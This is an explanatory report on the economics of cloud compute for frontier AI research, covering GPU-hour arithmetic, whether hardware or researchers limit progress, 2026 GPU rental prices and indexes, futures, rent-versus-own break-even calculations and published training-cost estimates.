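# Cloud computing for frontier AI research: cost, scale, and whether hardware or software limits progress

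## What compute is, and what it means for hardware or software to limit progress

Frontier AI research is the development of AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. It uses vast amounts of computing power, which people in the field call "compute". Some leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, own very few of the machines they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, companies that run data centres and sell access to the computers inside. Because compute can be bought this way, people in and around the field disagree about whether the supply of hardware or the supply of good ideas about how to use it sets the pace of progress.

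### Chips, operations and hours

Training or running an AI model means adding and multiplying enormous quantities of numbers. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total FLOP it takes. Outsiders can estimate that total from the hardware (how many chips ran, how fast and for how long) or from the number of parameters in the model, which are the numbers that training adjusts. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the strengths and limits of both methods.

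An accelerator is a chip that does many of these arithmetic operations at once. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which was not originally designed for AI (TechTarget, *What is an AI accelerator*). Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, can do about 989 trillion operations a second at a precision common in training. In practice it does far fewer, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from neighbouring chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that the H800, a variant with slower memory and connections, achieves 15% to 35% of its peak speed in the main stage of training.

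One GPU working for one hour is a GPU-hour, the usual unit of rental prices. Converting FLOP into GPU-hours takes one line:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

A training run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs about 9.4 million GPU-hours on H100s running at 30% of their peak speed. At $2 an hour, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume, it would cost about $19 million. One chip would take more than a thousand years, while ten thousand would take 39 days if they exchanged results fast enough to act as one machine. A group of accelerators wired to do this is called a cluster. The research group Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, or fifty times this example.

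A cloud provider rents out computing capacity. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards agency, lists the main features of this service. Customers obtain capacity themselves over a network and can take more or less as their needs change. The provider pools its machines among many customers and meters what each one uses. In infrastructure as a service, the form most relevant to AI research, the customer gets processors, storage and networking and installs whatever software it likes, while the provider keeps control of the underlying machines.

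Mell and Grance add that capacity will "often appear to be unlimited" to the customer. That is a reasonable description for a start-up that wants a few dozen GPUs, but it fits the largest customers badly, because no provider keeps as many machines idle as they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Anthropic about 1.2 million.

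### Experiments, final runs and customers

Developers use this compute in three main ways. They run experiments to test ideas at various scales before committing to them. They do final training runs, each of which produces a named model that the company releases. And they run finished models to answer customers' requests, which is called inference. Research compute consists of the compute used for experiments, final training runs, and generating training data.

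The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model, though quoted training costs often cover only that run. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. They found a similar pattern in the stock-market filings of two much smaller Chinese developers, with final runs taking about 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. The final runs' share of the computation performed is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often, between runs or after a failed job.

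Serving customers also takes a large part of the total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and half for inference in 2025, and a larger share for research in 2024. The two categories have started to overlap, because AI agents that write code for a developer's own researchers also run by inference. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI can speed up its own development, cites a July 2026 OpenAI announcement that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

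### What people mean when they say that hardware is the constraint

If anyone with money can rent computers by the hour, does hardware still hold research back, or only the lack of ideas? In that form the question is too loose to answer, because people who call hardware the constraint may be claiming any of these:

- Hardware growth explains most of the progress so far.
- A little more hardware would now add more than the same money spent on researchers.
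- Progress would stall if hardware stopped growing.

The claims concern the past, the next dollar and a hypothetical freeze, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Researchers need a common measure to divide past progress between hardware and software. They usually measure software progress by how much less compute is needed to reach the same capability. If new methods reach last year's capability with a third of the compute, software has become three times as efficient. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that efficiency.

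According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and scale has been the dominant factor in AI progress. That claim may well be right, but it depends on how fast software has improved, which is uncertain. A much-cited 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues has software efficiency tripling each year. Effective compute, the product of hardware and software growth, then grows fifteenfold a year, and hardware accounts for about 59% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add. But a 2026 newsletter article from Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year for software, with a likely range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, the hardware share falls to 41%, and across the likely range it runs from 70% down to 29%.

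Hardware and software progress are also harder to separate than the arithmetic suggests. Some methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the measured software progress may have come from using the same methods on more hardware. Hardware and software also grew together, which makes it hard to distinguish their effects statistically. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises this problem about existing estimates of the returns to research effort.

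"Hardware growth" here mostly means that developers paid for more compute. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved about 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training runs has risen about 3.5-fold a year. Better chips therefore explain the smaller part of the fivefold annual growth in training compute.

### An invented laboratory

Hardware can account for most past progress and still be the wrong thing to buy next. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory multiplies its compute by 1,000 and its software efficiency by 10 over five years. Its effective compute rises 10,000-fold, and hardware supplies three of those four factors of ten.

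This year the laboratory rents 100 million GPU-hours at $2.50 each, for $250 million, and its director has another $10 million to spend. That money could rent 4 million more GPU-hours, a 4% increase in compute, or hire ten more researchers at $1 million each. The director expects ten researchers to make training 8% more efficient, because the present staff has been too busy with ever larger runs to look for waste. By that estimate, hiring the researchers would bring twice the gain of renting more GPU-hours, and the laboratory will still be using their improvements after the rental has ended.

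If the director expected a gain of only 2% from the researchers, she should rent the chips instead, even though the laboratory's history would be the same. That history shows how much all the hardware contributed together, but her decision depends on how much the last few million GPU-hours would add, and the two amounts can be very different.

### If hardware stopped growing

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. It uses a measure from the evaluation group METR called the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. In the model, the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve only as fast as the compute for experiments allows. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore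 halves the growth rate of the time horizon, and if compute stops growing, progress eventually stops too. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, the paper forecasts that agents would reach month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued.

How much this supports the claim about a freeze depends on whether compute, rather than research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it does, but call that assumption contestable. In an appendix, they also model a version in which researchers contribute. In that version, progress slows but doesn't stop if the number of researchers keeps growing while compute does not. The historical record cannot show which version is right, because compute grew throughout the years they studied.

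Researchers may also be able to work around a compute shortage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* mentions better extrapolation from small experiments, cheaper experiments, approaches that depend less on compute, and algorithmic advances that need no experiments at all. Nobody knows how much these would help.

Whether a laboratory's progress would stall if it could never add more chips doesn't determine whether its next dollar is better spent on chips or on researchers. A laboratory might have the right mix of chips and staff today, so that neither is the better purchase, and still stop making progress if its stock of chips never grew again. Another might gain more from chips than from researchers this year, yet be able to keep progressing for a long time through software improvements alone.

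### Why a firm that can buy freely has no single constraint

The claim about the next dollar runs into a standard result in economics. Macmillan's *Determining the Optimal Input Mix*, a textbook chapter, states it as a rule: a firm that wants to keep costs down should buy inputs in such amounts that the last dollar spent on each adds the same output. For labour and rented equipment,

extra output from one more worker ÷ wage = extra output from one more machine ÷ rent

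In the chapter's example, one more worker adds 20 units of output for $10, and one more machine adds 100 units for $100. The machine adds more output, but labour yields 2 units per dollar and machines only 1, so the firm hires more people and rents fewer machines. As it does so, each further worker adds less and each remaining machine adds more, until a dollar yields the same output whether the firm spends it on workers or machines.

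Suppose a frontier developer could get as many chips and researchers as it could pay for. If it expected more from another dollar of compute than from another dollar of salaries, it would move money into compute until the advantage was gone. At that point, an extra dollar would help equally whether spent on hardware or researchers. The firm could still use more of both, but its budget would limit how much it could buy.

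Cunningham and colleagues infer from this that, in a cost-minimizing firm, an input's share of the budget equals its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of that input. They measure output here as total research effort, defined so that doubling every input doubles it. They cite an older estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. At that share, a $300 million budget would include $200 million for compute and $100 million for staff. Using 10% more compute would then raise research effort by about 6.7%, and using 10% more staff would raise it by about 3.3%. But the extra compute would cost $20 million and the extra staff $10 million, so both add the same amount of research effort per dollar. The larger percentage gain therefore does not show that compute is the bottleneck.

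Heavy spending on compute therefore does not show that a developer is short of compute, or that it has found the right balance. Managers can misjudge what another cluster or another team would add, and in that case, as Cunningham and colleagues note, the budget reflects only what the firm believes. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. To test the claim about the next dollar, one would still have to divide each answer by the cost of the doubling.

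### When money cannot buy enough in time

The rule fails when a firm has the money for more of an input but cannot get it quickly enough. That input is then a binding constraint in the strict sense, meaning that its shortage limits output at that time and another unit would be worth more to the firm than its price.

Hardware can limit progress for years. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and some take much longer. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives four to five years for Meta's Hyperion cluster and about two years for a significant upgrade to a chip factory.

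High prices do not strictly constrain a developer that can still get chips by paying more. But each dollar buys less compute, so under the equal-return rule the developer should shift some money towards researchers. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how demand exceeded supply this year and rents for the four-year-old H100 began to rise sharply after a long decline. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a rich enough bidder could in principle take over more, as far as present users and their contracts allow.

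Researchers can also be the scarce input. A firm can raise salaries quickly, but if progress depends on a few exceptional people, hiring many ordinary researchers may not substitute for them.

How strictly hardware limits progress depends on the time allowed. Within a week, a research team can use only the cluster its employer has already reserved, and if the queue is full, more money won't help. Within months, the employer may be able to outbid another tenant for capacity. Over two or three years, it can pay for new data centres, so hardware remains a strict constraint only if chip production or the power supply falls behind.

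## What an hour of rented compute costs, and how the price is set

In late November 2026, renting an H100 for an hour cost about $3, and renting a B200, a newer and much faster Nvidia chip, cost about $7. These are averages over many sellers. Each customer's price depends mostly on how long the customer commits to renting and whether the provider may take the chips back during the rental.

### On-demand, interruptible and term rental

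An on-demand customer starts and stops when it likes and pays by the hour. Providers usually post a fixed on-demand price and seldom change it, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys GPU rental prices and also arranges some rentals. When demand rises, the chips sell out first and the price jumps later, so chips can be scarce even while the posted price is steady.

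Interruptible rental, which providers call "spot", is usually cheaper than on-demand rental because the provider may withdraw the chips at short notice. Traders also use "spot" for any price paid today, whether or not the rental is interruptible. The cloud company Spheron (2026) listed a B200 on 28 November at $11.06 an hour on demand and $5.25 interruptible. Interruptible rental suits work that splits into small independent jobs, but not a training run across thousands of chips, because losing some of them can halt the whole run and send it back to its last saved copy. The discount is also not guaranteed. Early in 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for interruptible B200s.

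In a term rental, the customer commits to a number of chips for months or years. Most rental business takes this form, and large neoclouds prefer terms of at least a year. Smaller AI companies typically sign for one to three years, while frontier developers sign most of the four- and five-year contracts, which can cover tens of thousands of GPUs. For terms of a year or more, providers typically want about 25% upfront.

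The two sides negotiate these contracts privately, often under non-disclosure agreements. A large customer may specify its cluster's networking and storage, and the prepayment and starting date are also negotiated, so even published prices would be hard to compare. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract with the neocloud and resells the compute to an AI developer, because lenders trust the hyperscaler to pay. Outsiders can estimate an hourly rate from the contract total a listed company discloses, but only by guessing what the total includes.

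### What the hourly price includes

*Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026), from the Chinese price agency Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), defines the agency's standard product as one GPU-hour on a complete server with eight H100s. The price includes value-added tax and the electricity the GPUs use. The rent also has to cover the building, cooling, the network between servers, technicians, loan interest and the provider's profit. Providers may charge separately for storage and outgoing data.

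By rough arithmetic, the chips and buildings cost far more than the electricity. SemiAnalysis equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, or about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of everything else that draws power. At an assumed 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 17 cents per GPU-hour. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the cost of building a megawatt of capacity, spread over five years, at $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year. With 480 GPUs to the megawatt running all year, that comes to between $2.05 and $2.70 per GPU-hour. Rents in late 2026 were well above these costs combined.

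### Why four indexes give different prices for a B200

CF Benchmarks (2026), a publisher of financial indexes, noted when it introduced an H100 index in July that no single transparent reference price had become widely established. Several firms now compete to supply one. In early December 2026, four of their indexes for the B200 ranged from about $6.62 to $8.92 an hour, a gap of 35%.

Ornn, a compute marketplace, uses completed trades instead of list prices, according to *Investing in Ornn* by a16z crypto, an investor in the company. Silicon Data publishes a daily rental index for the B200. For the older H100 and A100, it has separate series for neoclouds and hyperscalers.

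Platts, the arm of S&P Global best known for pricing oil, began publishing US compute prices on 1 December. It publishes 16 prices a day, as 吳 (2026) reported in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*. For each of four Nvidia chips, it prices on-demand and interruptible use, both per GPU-hour and per million tokens (fragments of text) that a model produces.

SemiAnalysis combines quotes from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces into a price index every hour, giving hyperscalers the most weight, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. This weighting probably raises the index, because hyperscalers generally charge more. SemiAnalysis also rejects implausible jumps and reuses the last price for a while when a new one is missing, which steadies the index but can make it slow to move. The H100 index, unlike the B200 index, also includes survey data on private contracts.

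Even for the same chip in the same week, advertised rates and completed rentals can give very different prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53. Given that difference, and Spheron's two prices for the same B200, a 35% gap between indexes is not surprising.

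An index can also fail to reflect a shortage. Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis' H100 composite fell slightly, from $2.84 to $2.80. Over the same months, the rate for one-year contracts in its survey rose from $1.70 to $2.35, and by February on-demand H100s had sold out.

### The fall in 2025 and the rise in 2026

H100 rents had been falling since 2023. According to SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 by October 2025. Carmen Li, chief executive of Silicon Data, recalled in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that people had asked her why anyone needed a price index when prices would only fall. Early in 2026, rents began to rise for both old and new chips.

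The B200's rental price rose fastest. The investor Tunguz wrote on his blog that its price on Ornn's index went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. He also gave the B200's premium over the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. The table's H200 prices for those dates are the B200 prices minus that premium. The September figures come from 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, and the November figures from Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, whose page also lists the company's GPU prices.

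| Date in 2026 | Index | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Ornn | – | $2.03 | $2.31 |
| April | Ornn | – | $3.15 | $4.95 |
| Early August | Ornn | $2.69 | – | – |
| 7 September | Ornn | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |
| About 21 November | Silicon Data | $3.10 | – | $6.94 |

The March figure for the B200 looks suspiciously low because it is below the $2.35 that SemiAnalysis found for one-year contracts on the much slower H100 that month. The true rise may therefore have been less than threefold. According to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, Silicon Data's own B200 price rose by only 28% between May and November, though this was still clearly more than the rise for the H100 or A100. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply.

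Tunguz links the jumps in B200 rental prices to the release of new frontier models. This is plausible, since serving a popular model's users requires chips. But major releases are now so frequent that almost any jump will fall close to one.

Under the equal-return rule, higher rents are a reason to spend more on researchers, unless the usefulness of compute has risen by as much. This applies even to a developer with a cheap contract from 2025 if it can sublet its chips, as SemiAnalysis reports that some renters do, because it could have sold each hour it uses at today's rate.

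### Why rents for older chips rose

Ornn remarked in September that buyers were paying more for the H100, even though its value should have fallen under standard depreciation models, in which a chip loses value each year as it ages and better ones arrive. Most of the industry had expected H100 rents to drop once B200s became common, because the B200 does the same work for less.

The expectation depends on customers being able to get the newer chip. Suppose a B200 does twice the work of an H100. If B200s are plentiful at $5 an hour, nobody should pay more than $2.50 for an H100. If the B200's rent rises to $7, the H100 is worth up to $3.50, even though it is older. If B200s have sold out, that limit no longer applies, and the H100 can rent for as much as its work is worth to the customer.

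According to SemiAnalysis, AI agents and image and video generators increased the demand for inference in early 2026, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Memory prices had also soared, with contract prices for one common type heading for five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the increase in their costs, so some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters.

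Few old chips came back onto the market, because AI developers renewed their H100 contracts. Some customers renewed at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some signed for another four years. H100s also remained good value for some training work, so not all of the demand came from customers who couldn't get newer chips.

This explanation fits the prices, but much of the detail comes from a firm that brokers rentals and hears mainly from people looking for chips. The explanation also implies that rents for old chips could fall quickly if new ones became plentiful.

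### Term rates and the forward curve

Longer commitments have generally brought lower rates. Cape Fear Advisors found from disclosed revenue that three-to-six-month contracts at CoreWeave, a large neocloud, brought in about $40 million per megawatt a year, against $9.7 million to $18.7 million for five-year contracts elsewhere. At 480 GPUs per megawatt, that is roughly $9.50 per GPU-hour against $2.30 to $4.45. Contract length explains only part of this gap, because the cheapest five-year deal, between the data-centre company IREN and Microsoft, dates from November 2025, before prices rose.

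In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand rental, because some companies would pay extra to be sure of getting chips. Between May and November, however, the on-demand price of a B200 rose 28%, while the 12-month rate rose only 22% and the 24-month rate 14%.

To show what a lower term rate is worth, this example assumes a laboratory needs 10,000 B200s for 90 days, or 21.6 million GPU-hours. It uses Silicon Data's on-demand rate of $6.94 per GPU-hour and assumes a discount of 10% for a 12-month term and 20% for a 24-month term.

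| | Hourly rate | Cost of the 90 days | Total the laboratory must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | $6.94 | $150 million | $150 million |
| 12-month term | $6.25 | $135 million | $548 million |
| 24-month term | $5.55 | $120 million | $972 million |

Under the 12-month contract, the laboratory owes rent for the other 275 days too, which the apparent $15 million saving leaves out. If the chips stood idle on those days, each hour of use would have cost more than $25. The 25% prepayment alone would be $137 million, nearly the whole on-demand bill. Without subletting, the 12-month term is cheaper only if the laboratory needs the chips for at least 329 days.

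The 12-month contract beats on-demand rental if the renter can sublet the remaining hours for more than about $6.02 each. A term contract is therefore partly a bet on future rental prices, one that would usually have lost in 2025 but often have paid off in 2026.

On-demand rental may not be available at this scale. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. A laboratory that needs 10,000 chips on a given date may have to sign a one-year contract just to get them.

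Term rates also reflect expectations about future prices. If a 12-month term costs $6.25 an hour and a 24-month term costs $5.55, the implied rate for the second year is $4.85, ignoring interest, because the two years must average $5.55. Repeating this calculation for a series of future dates gives a forward curve.

Silicon Data found that its curve had implied $3.91 an hour for a B200 in November 2026, while the actual price was $7.21, or 84% higher. The curve could still be useful, since this was one miss during an unusual boom. The rate at which people will sign today is also not purely a forecast, because a provider may accept less than it expects to earn later in return for a certain income. But a laboratory that had used the curve to budget for November could have bought little more than half the compute it had planned.

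### What GPU futures would change for a renter

A futures contract would let a renter fix a price without committing to rent the chips. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that CME, the Chicago derivatives exchange, planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rents from that date, using Silicon Data's indexes. That date no longer holds because of an extension at the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator. A rival exchange, ICE, announced similar plans in May based on Ornn's index, as Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*. The ICE contracts settle in cash, so sellers don't have to deliver GPU-hours.

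Suppose the laboratory plans its 90-day run for next summer and buys futures on 21.6 million GPU-hours at $6.50. If the index averages $8.50 that summer, it receives $2 per GPU-hour from the futures, or $43 million, which covers the rise in its rent. If the index averages $4.50, it loses $43 million on the futures but saves the same amount on rent. Either way it pays about $6.50 per GPU-hour and has no obligation for the following nine months, but it may have to put up cash along the way if the futures price falls.

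The protection works only to the extent that the laboratory's rent follows the index. Its rent could easily diverge from the index, because four indexes are 35% apart and one provider charges twice as much for a B200 on demand as for an interruptible one.

Futures could also benefit providers, and that might eventually matter more to renters. Neoclouds like long contracts partly because lenders accept them as security, and SemiAnalysis argues that lenders lack good tools for pricing and managing the risk in GPU loans. A provider that locked in its future income by selling futures might be able to borrow without a five-year customer, and so offer shorter terms. That would require a market deep enough for very large trades in futures that settle several years ahead.

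Futures cannot supply chips in a shortage, and a hedge based on a slow-moving index might not pay out either. In early 2026, on-demand H100s sold out while SemiAnalysis' composite index stayed at about $2.80 an hour. Futures on such an index would not have given a laboratory the money to outbid other buyers.

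## Renting compared with owning the same chips

A laboratory worried about rising rental prices can buy the chips instead. It then pays for them even when they are idle, so whether buying costs less than renting depends heavily on how steadily the laboratory can use them.

### What an hour costs the owner

The largest cost is the purchase price, which the owner has to recover with interest over the years the chip stays in service. Spreading a price P over n years at an interest rate r gives equal payments:

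annual payment = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The other costs come on top, and the total is divided by the hours of use:

owner's cost per hour used = (annual payment on chips and network + electricity + building + repairs and staff) ÷ (8,760 × utilization)

Utilization here means the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which the chip has work to do, regardless of how fast it runs. SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model* uses much the same list of costs. Shorter formulas, such as the one in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), count only depreciation, power and maintenance, which makes owning look cheaper than it is.

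The Energy Mag's *IREN Doubles GPU Fleet With $193M Blackwell Purchase to Accelerate AI Pivot* (2025) reports that the data-centre company IREN ordered 4,200 B200s in August 2025 for about $193 million including ancillary equipment, or about $46,000 per GPU. The table assumes that this equipment includes the network. Its interest rate is in line with the "high single-digit" rate on IREN's lease for an earlier order, and its power figure is based on IREN's plan to fit 20,000 GPUs into 50 megawatts. The other rates are assumptions, and the table also assumes that the chip has no resale value at the end.

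| Item | Basis | Cost per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | $46,000 over five years at 8% | $11,500 |
| Electricity | 2.5 kilowatts at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour | $1,750 |
| Building and cooling | $150 per kilowatt per month | $4,500 |
| Repairs and staff | 5% of the purchase price | $2,300 |
| Total | | $20,050 |

An hour of use costs $2.29 if the chip is busy all year, or $3.27 if it is busy 70% of the time. As a rough check, *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the five-year cost of a server with eight B300s, a newer and more expensive chip, at $1.013 million, or about $2.89 per GPU-hour.

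The service life is the least certain number. The cost of an hour at full use rises to $3.01 if the chip is worth running for only three years, and falls to $2.11 if it lasts six.

### Break-even at 2025 and 2026 rents

Owning beats on-demand rental when the laboratory would use the chip for more than a certain share of the year:

break-even utilization = annual cost of owning ÷ (8,760 × rental price)

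In 2025, Converge Digest reported that IREN expected its 23,000 GPUs to bring in more than $500 million a year, or about $2.48 per GPU-hour. The fleet included several kinds of chip, so this only approximates the rent for a B200. At that rate, an owner breaks even with renting if the chips are in use 92% of the time. Few research clusters are that busy, so in 2025 most laboratories would have saved little or nothing by buying.

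By late November 2026 the on-demand rate was $6.94 an hour, and the same owner needed only 33%. A B200 rented out for a full year at that rate brings in $60,800, more than IREN paid for one.

But that owner bought in 2025, before server makers raised their prices, and rents may not stay this high for five years. The last two rows of the next table assume a purchase price 50% higher. The final row also assumes that rent falls by 18% a year, the rate at which A100 rents have fallen since 2020 according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026). The rent shown in that row is a five-year average, with earlier years weighted more heavily to account for interest.

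| Purchase | Owner's cost at full use | Rent | Break-even utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 price, 2025 rent | $2.29 | $2.48 | 92% |
| 2025 price, late-2026 rent | $2.29 | $6.94 | 33% |
| Price 50% higher, late-2026 rent throughout | $3.08 | $6.94 | 44% |
| Price 50% higher, rent falling 18% a year | $3.08 | $5.00 | 62% |

If rents fell by 30% a year instead, the break-even would be 76%. So owning looks much better than in 2025, though much of the improvement would disappear if the shortage ended soon after the purchase.

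A laboratory with a five-year contract pays for idle hours just as an owner does, so the formula does not apply to term rental, and the laboratory can compare the contract rate directly with the owner's cost at full use. The provider's profit explains part of the difference between the two. SemiAnalysis says that neoclouds lock in annual returns in the teens on most of their long contracts. Replacing the 8% in the cost table with 15% adds about $0.25 an hour. A company that can borrow cheaply might want to own the chips to save that money, but a loss-making developer may be unable to raise capital on better terms than its provider can.

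### What older training-cost estimates show about renting

The difference between owning and renting also affects published estimates of what a model cost to train. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), the best-known historical study, covers 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. An earlier summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), covers up to 45.

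Their main method charges a training run only for the value that the hardware loses while the run uses it. They started from the price of the chips and servers, added 23% for the network, and assumed that the value falls by about 28% a year, the rate at which newer GPUs were improving on price. For a run that is short compared with the life of the chips, this gives roughly

amortized cost = value of a chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

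and they added electricity. For OpenAI's GPT-4 the result was $40 million, although the hardware had cost about $800 million to buy. Across the sample, amortized cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

The second method multiplied the chip-hours by a historical cloud price, usually the price for a three-year commitment. Its cost estimates were about twice as high on average as those from the first method, but they grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year.

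Cottier and colleagues say that the cloud method overestimates costs, because many frontier developers owned their chips or had negotiated private rates. But the amortized method omits some of the costs of owning chips: interest, the data-centre building, maintenance and its staff, and the hours when the chips stand idle between runs. The study therefore doesn't show that renting costs twice as much as owning.

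Those omissions could account for the whole gap. By their depreciation rate, the $46,000 B200 would lose about $36,800 of its value in five years, or $0.84 an hour. Electricity brings this to $1.04, less than half of the $2.29 in the example above, and that $2.29 includes no profit for a provider. (It does include the cautious assumption that the old chip sells for nothing.)

Only two models had reported costs to compare with the estimates. OPT-175B cost $1.98 million according to Meta's logbook, which is more than both the cloud estimate of $1.5 million and the amortized estimate of $0.7 million. BLOOM, a model from an open research project, probably cost about $1.2 million, which is between the amortized estimate of $0.8 million and the cloud estimate of $2 million. The amortized estimate was too low for both models, but two models are too few to settle which method is better.

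The study is more reliable on growth than on the cost of any one model, because both methods gave nearly the same trend. A reader who doesn't know which method produced a single model's figure could be wrong by a factor of two, even before counting other errors.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

The Chinese developer DeepSeek priced its V3 model as if it had rented the chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s. Nearly all of it, 2.664 million hours, went into the main stage of training. Extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000 hours, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

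2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The published figure multiplies measured GPU-hours by an assumed rate of $2 per hour, so it may not be an amount anyone actually paid. Zeoli puts the price of an H100, including its share of server, network and storage, at $40,000. At that price, buying a similar cluster of 2,048 GPUs would cost about $82 million, nearly fifteen times the published figure.

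DeepSeek stated plainly that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and test runs. Other costs are missing too:

- the pay of the researchers and engineers
- the cost of obtaining and preparing the training data
- hours when the cluster stood idle
- presumably, the training of the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning
- the chips needed to serve the finished model to users

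Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. At the same $2 rate, V3 would then cost $6.7 million to $22 million, still excluding staff. The multiple may well be higher, because final runs made up a small share of research spending at the companies Denain and Wu examined.

The published figure also depends on when and where the chips are rented. Few price indexes cover the H800, so the next table uses H100 rental prices and keeps the number of GPU-hours the same. The hyperscaler and specialist prices come from *AquiLLM* (2026), which took them from the providers' pages in September. The October 2026 prices come from EconoTimes.

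| Rent used | Per GPU-hour | Cost of the V3 run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's assumption, 2024 | $2.00 | $5.6 million |
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $4.7 million |
| Specialist clouds' list prices, September 2026 | $2.00–3.50 | $5.6–9.8 million |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $7.6 million |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $9.8 million |
| Hyperscalers' list prices, September 2026 | $7–11 | $20–31 million |

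These costs are slightly too high because the faster H100 would probably need somewhat fewer hours. Even so, the same run could cost $5 million or $31 million with no change to the model or method. GPU-hours are therefore more useful than dollars for comparing developers' efficiency.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists models from other developers who calculated costs in the same way. One training stage of MiniMax-M1 used 512 H800s for three weeks, or 258,048 GPU-hours, at a stated cost of $0.53 million, which is again about $2 per GPU-hour.

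### Who bears the risk that chips lose value

An owner bears the whole risk that a chip will lose value. If a better chip halves the old one's rental price, the owner has already paid for the old one. An on-demand renter bears none of this risk and can switch to the better chip the next day, but has no protection if rents go up.

Under a term contract, the renter bears the risk of falling prices until the contract ends, and the provider bears it afterward. Suppose a laboratory rents a B200 for two years at $5.55 an hour and the market rate drops to $3 after the first year. In the second year, the laboratory pays about $22,000 more than the market rate for that GPU. The provider loses nothing until the contract ends, when it has to find a new customer at the lower rate.

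*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) argues that this next rental determines the value of the machines. Its price has a floor, because the provider would rather accept a low rent than leave a powered rack idle, and a ceiling, because a customer won't pay more than it would cost them to provide the same computing time themselves. Providers can seldom sell the hardware instead, since the credit agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and a third neocloud, Nscale, bar them from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business.

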